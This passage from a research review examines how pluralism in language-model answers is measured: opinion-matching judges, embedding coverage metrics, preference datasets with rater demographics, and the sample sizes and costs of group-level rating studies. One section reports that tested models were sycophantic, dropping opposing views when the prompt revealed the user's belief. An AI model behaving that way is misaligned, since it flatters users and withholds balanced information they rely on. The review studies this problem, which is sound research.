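In response to a peer reviewer, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the judge's matching decisions, and the judge agreed with them 80% of the time. Most of its errors were false matches between subtly different opinions on the same topic, such as, perhaps, "disabled people should have parking permits" and "disabled people should have better buses". If the judge found matches in half of the 100 decisions and nearly all its errors were false matches, up to 40% of those matches were wrong.

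The researchers argue that the judge's leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models because it applies to all of them. That would hold only if the errors were spread evenly across models. A long answer that covers many topics gives a lenient judge more chances to find a false match, so wordier models could gain an advantage. Measuring the judge's error rate separately for each model would show whether they do.

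Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, found related weaknesses when they tested language models on 762 arguments about 100 controversial topics. GPT-4o had expanded each argument into five paragraphs in the style of Reddit posts. When other models counted the distinct opinions in a passage, they tended to count too many. They also misread concessions, in which a writer grants a point before arguing against it. One expanded argument admits that Marvel tells good stories about teams of heroes, then argues that DC has better individual characters. A system that extracts both halves as separate opinions would treat the praise for Marvel as a view the writer was arguing for, when it was only a concession. A system that made such errors while processing the comments would distort the checklist, and one that made them while reading a model's answer would distort that model's score.

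The same referee asked whether people also see answers with higher PluralEval scores as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues had not tested this, and replied that raters would need to know all the views in a thread to judge coverage. OvertonBench avoids this problem because each rater needs to know only their own view. Running both methods on the same questions would show whether people feel represented by an answer when the judge marks their opinion as covered.

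#### When the user reveals a belief

PluralEval's main finding is that the models it tested were sycophantic. When the prompt revealed the user's belief, they covered fewer of the opinions in the thread, mainly because they left out opposing views. PluralEval also tested whether models could identify which of two opinions was more popular on Reddit. In one version of this test, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a user's belief.

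*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains why sycophancy matters for distributional pluralism too. Suppose half of all users say they favour car-free streets, half say they oppose them, and the model agrees with everyone. Its answers then split 50/50, matching the population's views, although no user sees the other side. Evaluators who use only neutral prompts would miss this, so they need to repeat the test with prompts that state a view and compare the scores.

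A second referee objected that PluralEval's main experiment counted the opinions covered across several answers to the same prompt. Overton pluralism concerns the opinions covered within a single answer. If five answers each contain a different one of five opinions, their pooled coverage is 1, but the coverage of each answer is only 0.2.

The popularity measure is also rough. Every opinion gets the votes of the comment it came from, so the aside about barriers would get the same votes as the main point about the clinic. Another referee noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to the platform.

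### Measuring distances between texts

Instead of listing opinions, researchers can compare the embeddings of whole texts, which should be close together when the texts have similar meanings. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, use this to measure how much of the range of human writing a model reaches over many answers. Their method produces a coverage score and a validity score, which they call LLM Coverage (LLM-Cov) and In-Boundary Rate (IBR):

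LLM-Cov = |{h in H : d(h, M) ≤ ε}| / |H|

IBR = |{m in M : d(m, H) ≤ ε}| / |M|

Given a set of human texts H and a set of model texts M, d(h, M) is the distance from a human text h to its nearest model text, and d(m, H) is the distance from a model text m to its nearest human text. Two texts count as a match if they are at most ε apart. The researchers set ε to the median distance between a human text and its 15th-nearest human neighbour.

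Their example uses a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a rope. Four people answer "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model answers "lasso cattle", "create a swing" and "use it as a lash". The model's first answer matches both human lasso answers and its second matches the human swing answer. LLM-Cov, the share of human answers that the model matches, is therefore 3/4. IBR, the share of model answers that match a human answer, is 2/3 because nobody in the sample suggested a lash. But a rope can serve as a lash, so an unmatched answer may be sensible and missing from the human answers only because the sample is small.

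For a human baseline, Yang and colleagues scored another set of human texts of the same size as if a model had written it. They used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and three tasks: short Harry Potter fan fiction, a test that asks for ten unrelated words, and the rope test.

| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | Validity, models | Validity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
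| Uses for a rope | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Fan fiction | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A second group of people matches only about 89% of the first group's texts, so 0.89 is a more realistic target than 1. The models scored slightly higher than people on validity. They mostly produced texts close to something a person had written, but they matched typical human texts more often than unusual ones, and this narrowness would have looked like a strength if validity were the only score.

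Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, increased coverage on the rope task from 0.21 to 0.50 and lowered validity from 0.97 to 0.92. A developer who measured only coverage would miss the drop in validity. The models are small, so these figures don't describe today's leading chatbots.

#### Would this work for opinions?

Yang and colleagues tested creative tasks and mention free-text survey answers only as a possible extension. One obstacle to that extension is that the scores depend on ε. The models' coverage of rope uses was 21% of the human baseline with a stricter setting and 60% with a looser one. The models stayed below the baseline in both cases, so the finding that they cover less than humans is more reliable than any single percentage.

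Distance is also less informative for longer texts. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of neighbouring texts. For suggested uses of a rope, they found 77% of the matched human and model answers clearly similar. For fan fiction of 200 to 250 words, 52% were clearly similar in theme and 32% in events. Two paragraphs about car-free streets could likewise count as a match because both discuss traffic and shops, even if only one is in favour of banning cars.

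The people and the model should also respond to the same prompt. The human stories were excerpts that fans had published online, while the models wrote complete stories on request. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the differences. Comparing chatbot answers with angry letters to a newspaper would have the same problem.

### Which topics appear, and in what combination

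Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, also use embeddings, but they first divide each text into sentences. They studied Goodreads reviews of 100 books. For each book, they embedded the sentences from 1,000 human reviews and clustered them into topics, such as the pace of the plot. They then described each review by how many of its sentences fell into each topic, and clustered the reviews into five "perspectives", each a typical combination of topics.

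For every book, five models wrote 100 reviews in each of several ways. A topic or perspective counts as covered if at least one of these reviews falls into it. The table shows the results with persona prompts, where each model wrote every review as a different person.

| Model | Topics covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 98% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 38% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 76% | 40% |
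| OLMo 2 7B | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 50% |

Human reviews that the researchers had set aside covered 98% of the perspectives. Gemini's reviews mentioned almost everything that readers talk about, but most combined the topics in similar ways. Majer and colleagues conclude that the models' diversity is superficial. In the car-free example, a model might mention air quality, parking and cost across its hundred answers without ever writing one that someone who cares only about parking would give.

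The models rank in exactly the opposite order in the two columns, which suggests another explanation. The researchers grouped the reviews by the number of sentences on each topic, which may have put long reviews together because they were long. A model that writes long reviews would then cover many topics and few perspectives. Grouping the reviews by the share of sentences on each topic instead, as in the paper's formal definition, would test this.

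Sentences in the same topic cluster can also express opposite opinions. The researchers checked their clusters by giving GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and one from another, and asking it to find the odd one out. It succeeded in 72% to 95% of cases, depending on the difficulty, compared with 20% for guessing. One error involved a cluster about lists of must-read books, which contained both "Read this book before you die" and a complaint that the book didn't deserve its place on such lists. The embeddings had grouped these sentences by subject, despite the reviewers' opposite verdicts. This would be a serious failure for contested questions, because supporters and opponents of a policy often discuss the same things.

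This method doesn't measure validity either, because it leaves out sentences that don't fit any human topic. A model could add points that no reader has ever raised without lowering its coverage.

### Do the scores say anything about a named group?

An evaluator can learn little from any of these scores about whether an answer fits demographic groups such as pensioners, Catholics or Nigerians. The clusters contain people who voted alike, or texts with similar content, and members of one demographic group can be spread across all of them.

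Suppose 60 people, 12 of them pensioners, answer the question about car-free streets. Their votes produce three clusters, and the model's answer covers two of them, A and B.

| Cluster | All participants | Pensioners | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: expand broadly | 36 | 4 | Yes |
| B: expand with exemptions | 18 | 3 | Yes |
| C: keep current access | 6 | 5 | No |

The unweighted coverage is 2/3, or 0.67, and the weighted coverage is 54/60, or 0.90. But only 7 of the 12 pensioners (58%) belong to a covered cluster. An evaluator could calculate such a score for any group g by using the group's own shares as weights:

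coverage for g = Σ P(y | g) × c(y).

Here P(y | g) is the share of the group that holds view y, c(y) is 1 if the answer covers y and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all the views.

Even this could be misleading, because c(y) depends on everyone in the cluster. If the 4 pensioners in cluster A rate the answer 2 and the other 32 members give it an average of 4.5, the cluster's mean is 4.2 and the view counts as covered. The pensioners may want the same policy as the others but still feel that the answer ignores their reasons for it. Looking directly at the ratings of the group's members is therefore better.

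OvertonBench comes closest to making it possible to score answers against a group's views, because its participants come from a known population and the researchers know their sex, ethnicity and party. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues used these data to check whether their automated judge was equally accurate for different groups, and did not report how well the models represented each group. With about 60 people per question, a group that makes up a tenth of the sample would have only about six raters.

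The other three methods cannot fill the gap with their current data. PluralEval can describe the opinions in Reddit threads, but a thread doesn't show which comments came from pensioners. Majer and colleagues compare reviews without using the reviewers' backgrounds, and Yang and colleagues treat each set of human texts as a single community. Research that starts from demographic groups lacks written answers to compare against. Wu and colleagues, for example, simulated demographic groups but scored the result against national survey answers.

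Wu and Bodhwani argue that a benchmark for Overton pluralism should record who validated each view as reasonable, because this determines whose range of views the benchmark measures. They describe versions for particular countries or subgroups as future work. Researchers could adapt the OvertonBench procedure by recruiting only pensioners, for example, and having them write statements, vote on one another's statements and rate the models' answers. The clusters would then represent the views among pensioners, including disagreements that a national sample would include too few pensioners to show.

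## Which datasets record what groups think of free-form answers, and what do they lack?

Recruiting members of a group, such as pensioners, to rate every new model would be slow and expensive, so researchers prefer to reuse existing preference datasets, which contain prompts, answers and people's ratings of the answers. Several of these datasets now record who the raters were, but that alone doesn't make them suitable for studying groups.

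### What an adequate dataset would contain

Suppose a researcher wants to know which answers about car-free streets suit pensioners and which suit students. The dataset would need:

- prompts like those people really send to chatbots, because ratings of unusual prompts may not apply to ordinary ones
- candidate answers that differ in the values they express, because raters can choose only among the answers on offer
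- the raters' backgrounds, so that the researcher can tell pensioners from students
- many raters from each group for the same answers, because a difference in ratings could otherwise come from the answers
- several languages, because an English dataset excludes most pensioners in France or Brazil
- permission to reuse the data, from the raters as well as from whoever collected it.

Some of these requirements conflict. Prompts are most realistic when raters write their own, but then nobody else rates the same prompt. Detailed backgrounds make more group comparisons possible, but they make raters easier to identify. Wu and Bodhwani add that a dataset can record a trait without including enough people who have it. For example, a dataset that records religion but has only two Buddhist raters is of little use for learning what Buddhists prefer.

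### Groups of recruited raters

The most direct way to learn which groups people belong to is to recruit them and ask about their backgrounds. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, so later researchers can form groups the original team did not plan for.

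Because the participants wrote their own prompts, each prompt in PRISM has one rater. The dataset can show whether older people rate a model higher on average, but not whether they as a group like a particular answer. The averages can also mislead. Kirk and colleagues found that some groups raised certain topics more often than others did, so a model could look popular with a group because it handles the topics that group raises most often well.

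The researchers also told the models to keep their answers to 50 words, partly so that length would not affect the ratings. PRISM therefore provides little evidence about long-form answers. All its answers come from models available in late 2023. The participants were English speakers on the platform Prolific, who may differ from other people in their countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) points out that over 65% of the participants were White and over 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

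*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has the opposite strengths. It was designed to have enough raters per conversation to compare demographic groups. Its two sets contain conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the larger set, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. *SimBench* (2025) reuses this set to test whether models can simulate people, and groups the raters by country, age, gender and education. For the smaller set, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation, including 23 from Black raters, 25 from White raters and 22 from Latino raters.

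With the smaller set, a researcher can check whether Black and White raters disagree about a particular reply. But the raters judged only whether the replies were unsafe, for example because of harmful content, bias or misinformation, not whether a reply expressed their views or which of several replies they preferred. Two groups could agree that every answer about car-free streets is safe and still want very different answers.

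### Groups that people choose for themselves

Group labels can also come from communities that people have joined. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) built a dataset from 187 Reddit communities on politics, gender and sexuality, science, finance and history, using posts that ask questions as prompts and users' comments as answers. Early comments get more votes because more people see them, so *ComPO* counted one comment as preferred over another only if it was posted later and still received at least twice as many upvotes. This produced about 1.37 million training pairs.

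Community labels can capture shared norms that demographic traits would miss. For example, one history forum requires detailed answers with cited sources, while another covers similar questions without that rule. But people may upvote a comment because it is funny or useful, not because they agree with it. Reddit publishes only vote totals, so the dataset can't show how divided a community is. The communities also voted on different comments, so a researcher can't see how conservatives and liberals would each vote on the same two answers.

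The community label also adds little when a model predicts the votes. Kumar and colleagues trained a reward model with and without the community's name, and including the name raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.2% on politics and from 66.1% to 66.2% on science. One explanation is that a post often reveals its community. In a separate analysis, they found that adding the name helped a chat model less when the community was easy to guess from the post.

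The researchers could not recruit enough members of each community to evaluate the chat model, so they hired people who resembled the members and asked them which answer would get more upvotes. These raters chose the model given the community's name 46.5% of the time and the model without it 37.1% of the time; the rest were ties. Because 42% of the raters did not use the community they judged even occasionally, the result partly reflects outsiders' guesses about what its members like.

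### Groups inferred from chat logs

A company with a chatbot has millions of realistic prompts but usually knows little about the people who wrote them. Mondal, Stokes and colleagues (2025) tried to infer both the groups and their preferences from conversation logs in *Group Preference Alignment*, a project led by Microsoft Research. They used 8,000 programming conversations from Microsoft Copilot and 8,200 from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. For creative writing, they used another 8,000 WildChat conversations from the United States and 800 from China.

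The method works in four steps:

1. A classifier reads each programming conversation and labels the user an expert or a novice. For creative writing, the user's country comes from the conversation's metadata.
2. GPT-4o judges from the user's next message whether the reply satisfied them. Thanks count as satisfaction, for example, and a complaint that the reply was too general does not.
3. GPT-4o writes down what each user seems to have wanted, compares batches of these notes from the two groups, and lists the differences.
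4. Differences that score high enough become a rubric, such as "novices want step-by-step guidance". If there are none, the rubric is empty and the chatbot treats both groups the same.

Allowing an empty rubric is a strength, because a method that must produce a difference between two groups will produce one even when they want the same thing.

The expertise labels are the weak point because the system infers them from the same conversations in which it looks for experts' preferences. Someone who asks for technical detail may be labeled an expert for that reason, and the rubric will then list technical detail as something experts want. Mondal and colleagues checked 100 labels and found strong agreement between the first author and GPT-4o (κ = 0.88), but both relied on the conversations and had no information about the users' actual experience. Country labels avoid this circularity, although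 a user's location is not always their nationality.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to opinions on contested questions. A user may thank the chatbot for an answer they disagree with, or complain about a formatting error in one they agree with. The method is better suited to learning how much explanation programmers want than what pensioners think about traffic.

### Invented groups and rewritten surveys

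*PERSONA* (2024) avoids recruiting raters by using synthetic people, with GPT-4 judging answers on their behalf. It has 100 training pairs per persona and 158,600 in total, which implies 1,586 personas. The personas are always available, so everyone who uses the dataset can test a model on the same ones. This helps test whether a method can adapt a model to many different sets of preferences. It is not evidence of what any real group prefers, because the judgments for a persona described as a retired farmer reflect what GPT-4 expects a retired farmer to think.

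The mix of personas also matters, and generating a thousand personas doesn't show how common each type is in a population. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas and found that only 22 (35%) explicitly discussed whether the personas were representative.

PLURAL combines real survey respondents with synthetic answers. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 of the 92 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept only questions about what people ought to do, such as how to weigh family against leisure. A language model then turned each respondent's survey answers into realistic dilemmas, each with two replies, one in line with the respondent's values and one opposed. The paper reports roughly 500,000 pairs, but the 2,000 people, 41 groups of questions and five pairs per group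 it describes would make 410,000.

This is similar to how Zhao, Xiao and colleagues rewrote OpinionQA, and it has the same drawback that no respondent saw the replies. Another concern is that the language model was given each respondent's demographic profile. A classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time using the synthetic replies, compared with 89% using the original survey answers and 20% by guessing. Some of the accuracy on the synthetic replies may come from cultural details in the text rather than from values.

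Agarwal and colleagues trained PLURAL versions of Llama 3.1 8B on data from individual countries. They then showed pairs of answers to people in India, Brazil and Japan and asked which was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. Evaluators chose the PLURAL version over the original model 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance.

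The test used the 36 prompts on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the gap on ordinary prompts may be smaller. The question also asks people to describe their country, and someone could call an answer typically Indian without wanting a chatbot to give it. The trained versions were much more alike than the countries are, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles.

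### How the datasets compare

Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, comes closest to meeting the listed requirements. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the dataset was built. The table compares it with the other datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the group label | What the preferences are | Raters per item | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
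| PRISM | Recruited: 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Ratings of short answers | 1 | 68,371 ratings |
| DICES, larger set | Recruited: 173 people in the US and India | Safety judgements | 60–70 | 990 conversations |
| DICES, smaller set | Recruited: 104 usable raters in the US | Safety judgements | 104 | 350 conversations |
| Community Alignment | Recruited: 3,603 people in five countries | Choice of one answer out of four | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | 233,319 comparisons |
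| ComPO | Self-chosen: 187 Reddit communities | Upvotes for users' comments | Only vote totals | 1.37 million pairs |
| Group Preference Alignment | Inferred from chat logs | Satisfaction guessed by GPT-4o | 1 | 25,000 conversations |
| PERSONA | Invented: 1,586 personas | Judgements by GPT-4 | No people | 158,600 training pairs |
| PLURAL | Survey: 2,000 respondents in 20 countries | Replies written to fit survey answers | No people | About 500,000 pairs |

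A dataset's size is a poor guide to how useful it is for studying groups. In two of the three datasets with the most pairs or comparisons, nobody rated a model's answer. The smaller DICES set has only 350 conversations, but it is the only dataset in the table in which more than 20 raters from each of several ethnic groups rated the same reply.

Community Alignment is also the only dataset here that is mainly in languages other than English, which make up 66% of its comparisons, against 1% in PRISM. ComPO and PLURAL are both in English. For PLURAL, this was intended to separate values from differences between languages.

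SPICA (2025) steers a model by putting examples of a group's preferences in the prompt. Wu and Bodhwani list its data and PRISM as sources of people's preferences in conversation. They advise users of either dataset to check who the raters were, which answers the raters could choose from, and whether the same people gave repeated judgements.

Most of these datasets are public, but some questions about reuse remain. ComPO's data comes from an April 2023 Reddit archive, which Kumar and colleagues describe as the last licensed one available to the public, so nobody can update the dataset the same way. They also warn that if a user deletes a comment after a model has trained on it, there may be no way to remove its influence. Participants in PRISM and DICES consented before taking part.

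### Raters can't choose a view that no answer expresses

Even a dataset with ideal raters can fail to record what a group prefers if the candidate answers are too similar. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", where some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, religious raters can choose only the one they dislike least. A model trained on their choices will learn which secular answers they tolerate, but not that they wanted a religious one.

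To find out how serious the problem is, the researchers compared what people prefer with what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with national samples matched on age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them in their own language, with four answers to each. Three answers were chosen by hand so that two leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

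The study's main results concern two value dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. On the first dimension, the researchers scored a traditional choice 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1, then averaged these scores for each person. They scored the second dimension the same way. They then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o score each model's answers by comparing them with the balanced answer.

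In every country, people's scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in all directions. Almost all of the models' English answers were both secular and self-expressive. According to Zhang and colleagues, they aligned with only 41% of human preference scores.

#### What the 41% means

The figure does not mean that people liked 41% of the models' answers. The researchers took the lowest score that any model received on each dimension, and counted the people who scored at least that much on both:

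s ≥ s_min and e ≥ e_min.

Here s is a person's score for secular values, e is their score for self-expression, and s_min and e_min are the models' lowest scores. If both minimums were 0.6, someone who scored 0.9 for secular values and 0.4 for self-expression would not count, because every model is more self-expressive than that person. The other 59% of people were therefore more traditional than every model, more concerned with security than every model, or both.

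The measure makes people look closer to the models than they are in one respect, because it counts people who were more secular than every model as matched. But two other features probably have the opposite effect. First, the main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant preferred the ordinary Llama answer, which is what the model writes by default.

Second, each person's score is based on few choices. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each participant saw around 14 such prompts, or seven per dimension if they were evenly divided. Someone who picked at random among the three hand-chosen answers would get a score with a standard error of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This noise spreads out people's scores more than the models' scores, because the models answered every prompt.

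People centre on "balanced", while all 21 models lean the same way. Noise can't explain this difference, so the main finding is more reliable than the exact percentage. The finding applies to answers in English. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and security-minded answers. Models released in 2024 produced the ordinary answers and the scores, so the experiment needs repeating with current models.

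#### Why more samples don't help

Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues checked how often a set of four such answers contained at least one that leaned towards a given value. On average across models, only 15% of the sets had an answer that leaned towards tradition, and 30% had one that leaned towards security.

If every answer has the same chance p of being traditional, the chance that at least one of four answers is traditional is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. If that chance is 15%, p is about 4%, and a rater would have to read about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. Raising the temperature did not reliably help either, because answers with different wording can still express the same values.

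A simple instruction worked much better. The researchers asked one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply. They call this negatively correlated sampling because writing one kind of answer makes the model less likely to write another of the same kind. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with an answer that stressed security rose to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value. The models could already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

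#### Do different candidates improve training?

To test whether this matters for training, the researchers prepared three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's opening prompts: answers from repeated runs of Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers from Llama with the new instruction. GPT-4o then simulated a rater who always preferred one value, such as tradition. The researchers used its choices to adapt two Llama models with four methods, and GPT-4o judged whether the adapted models expressed that value more than the originals.

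None of the methods worked well with ordinary candidate answers, even when the answers came from 21 models. The fine-tuned models' win rate rose from close to 50% to around 70% to 90% when the candidates were deliberately different. The prompts, the judge and the training methods stayed the same, so the candidates must have caused the improvement.

The experiment shows that a model can learn a value if the candidate answers express it. It doesn't show that religious people would like the adapted model, because GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results. Deliberately different answers may also be caricatures. If a model writes a "traditional" answer that no traditional person would give, raters may reject it for that reason, and the dataset will record this as a rejection of traditional answers. Checking the candidates with members of the group before collecting ratings would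 reduce this risk.

The instruction reduces the problem, but about 40% of the new sets still contained no traditional answer. PRISM's sliders let a participant who dislikes all four answers give them all low ratings, while someone who has to pick the best one cannot show that the right answer is missing.

### What Community Alignment contains

Zhang and colleagues collected the public dataset from 3,603 people hired through a data labelling platform. These annotators came from the same five countries as the 15,000 survey participants but were a separate group. They chose the best of four answers in conversations of two to four turns. For the opening turn, three of the answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was an ordinary Llama answer. Some opening prompts were written in advance, which allows several people to judge the same prompt, and others came from the annotators,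 which keeps them closer to ordinary use.

For 44% of the comparisons, the annotators also explained their choice. These explanations could show whether a group's members chose an answer for its values or its clarity, and might include views that none of the candidate answers expressed. In each country, the researchers selected a subset of annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. These subsets total 2,215 people but, unlike the survey samples, are not matched on education or region.

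The dataset's main weakness for studying groups is that too few people rated each item. At least ten annotators judged the same answers for only 2,582 prompts. At ten raters each, that is 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the dataset. Even if all ten lived in one country, they might include five women and five men, and perhaps one or two pensioners, far too few to show what pensioners think of a particular answer.

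The YouGov survey showed each prompt to far more people, about 5,000 in total or around 1,000 per country if the prompts were evenly distributed. That would be enough to compare pensioners with students in Brazil on a single set of answers. But the survey covers only 60 prompts. Its answers are mostly hand-picked examples of particular values, which makes it similar to a multiple-choice survey with paragraph-length options.

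### Which combinations nobody has covered

In an October 2026 review, Wu and Bodhwani take a wider view of the gaps. They sort studies by the kind of pluralism they aim for and the people they use as a reference. The 29 papers that met their criteria produce 38 entries because a paper can appear in more than one cell.

| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
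| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The clearest gap is in the top row, where no paper uses a country or subgroup as its reference. Wu and Bodhwani warn that someone may still have tried this, because they left out 41 related works that did not state both an aim and a human reference based on real data. They consider the other empty cell, steerable pluralism for whole populations, less meaningful because it depends more on how they classified the papers.

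The filled cells can make the evidence on free-form answers look stronger than it is, because the review counts studies of any format. Several of the entries for countries and subgroups rely on multiple-choice surveys such as GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA. If the table counted only people's judgements of free-form answers, the numbers in the bottom two rows would be lower.

The preference datasets can't easily fill the gap in the top row. Choosing the best of four answers shows which one a rater likes most, but not which other views they consider reasonable. OvertonBench records whether people say an answer represents them, but only in a general US sample, and the views in WildSCOPE come from Reddit users whose backgrounds are unknown.

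Wu and Bodhwani suggest filling this gap by asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and comparing which views each group considers defensible. For example, a question about car-free streets could show that pensioners and students both accept exemptions for disabled drivers, but only pensioners take the case for keeping current access seriously. A model's answer could then report both the agreement and the difference.

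### Is suitable data still missing?

In 2023, a researcher could reasonably say that no suitable data existed for fitting free-form answers to groups. That year, Zhao, Dang and Grover left long-form answers to future work. HH, an earlier and widely used dataset, has 169,352 comparisons but doesn't show which of its 115 annotators made each one. In 2024, *PERSONA* still cited the lack of group or individual information in earlier preference datasets as a reason for creating its own.

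PRISM and Community Alignment link thousands of people's judgments of free-form answers to their backgrounds. Community Alignment covers five languages, and its answers differ in the values they express. Researchers can use these datasets to train models on the choices of a particular group, or to estimate how groups differ on average across many prompts.

None of the datasets compared here has dozens of people from each of several groups judge the same free-form answers to contested questions and also includes answers that express those groups' values. DICES has enough raters from each group, but they judge only safety. Community Alignment has more varied answers, but too few raters for most prompts. There is even less evidence on long answers, since PRISM's are at most about 50 words.

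Even a dataset that met every requirement would not include judgements of a new model's answers. A researcher would have to recruit raters again or predict their judgements from the existing ones. Before relying on the predictions, the researcher would need to check them against judgements from real members of the group, such as pensioners.

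## How many raters does a group-level result need, and what do they cost?

The number of group members a researcher has to ask depends on how precise the result must be and whether it concerns a single answer or an average over many answers.

### The basic sample sizes

Suppose a researcher shows an answer about car-free streets to n randomly chosen pensioners and asks whether it represents their view. If p is the share of all pensioners who would say yes, the share in the sample has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of samples, the result lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, a distance known as the margin of error. The margin is widest when p is 50%, so researchers usually plan for that case. For a margin of 5 percentage points,

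n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2,

which means 385 pensioners. A margin of 10 points takes only 97, and one of 2.5 points takes 1,537, because halving the margin quadruples the sample.

Comparing pensioners with students takes a little more. The researcher wants a low risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, usually 5%, and a good chance of detecting one that does, usually 80%. This second probability is called the power of the test. The number of people needed in each group is

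n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. If 45% of pensioners and 55% of students say yes, n is about 390. A 5-point difference would take about 1,570 people in each group.

These figures are for one comparison. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so 60 questions require 2,700 comparisons. Even if the groups held identical views, about 135 of these would look significant at the 5% level. A common remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the 45 pairs on each question, which raises the required sample from 390 to about 840 people per group.

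### What OvertonBench can show about a group

In OvertonBench, which tests whether people feel represented by an answer, about 60 of the 1,208 participants answered each question. A group that makes up 13% of the sample, roughly the share of Black Americans in the US population, has about 8 members among those 60. The formula is only approximate for such a small sample, but it gives a margin of 35 points. If 4 of the 8 feel represented, an exact calculation puts the true share of the group that feels represented between 16% and 84%.

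Comparing these 8 people with the other 52 is hardly more informative, because the two shares would have to differ by about 53 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OvertonBench's sample is large by the standards of the field, but it provides very little information about how one of these groups sees a particular answer.

### The price of a full design

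Now suppose a researcher wants a margin of 5 points for each of 10 groups on each of 60 questions, for one model. The design needs

10 groups × 385 people × 60 questions = 231,000 judgements.

At two minutes per judgement, this is 7,700 hours of work. Poole-Dayan and colleagues paid OvertonBench's participants $13 an hour, and at that rate the judgements cost $100,100 before any platform fees.

This estimate assumes two minutes per comparison. Volunteers in the study by Krishna and colleagues needed about that long to compare two paragraph-length answers, but experts in other studies spent 15 minutes or more on a question. Each extra minute per comparison adds about $50,000. Each rater also has to read for two hours, and tired raters may become careless. Splitting the same number of judgements among more people avoids this.

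The price falls if groups overlap. A 70-year-old Catholic woman can count towards the results for pensioners, Catholics and women. If the ten groups are two genders, four age bands and four religions, 1,540 people could be enough instead of 3,850, as long as each age band and each religion has 385 members. That would reduce the pay to about $40,000. Some religions will be rarer than others on any recruitment platform, and the rarest group determines how many people the researcher has to find.

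### Averaging over questions

Many claims don't need a precise result for every question. A developer may only want to know how often a model's answers represent pensioners on average across questions. Each person then contributes several ratings to the same average, so the developer needs fewer people.

Several ratings from one person are worth less than the same number from different people, however. Some raters are generous and say yes to almost everything, while others rarely feel represented. Let ρ be the correlation between two ratings by the same person, after allowing for differences between questions. If each person rates m answers, the number of people needed for a 5-point margin is

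385 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

Every rating counts as if it came from a new person when ρ = 0, and a person's second rating adds nothing when ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.1, 60 ratings from one person give about as much information as 9 ratings from different people, and at ρ = 0.3, about as much as 3. The table compares several designs for 10 groups and 60 questions, assuming ρ = 0.1 where it matters. Pay is again calculated at $13 an hour, with two minutes per judgement.

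| What the researcher wants to know | Answers rated per person | People per group | Judgements | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share on every question, within 5 points | 60 | 385 | 231,000 | $100,100 |
| Share on every question, within 10 points | 60 | 97 | 58,200 | $25,220 |
| Average over all questions, within 5 points | 60 | 45 | 27,000 | $11,700 |
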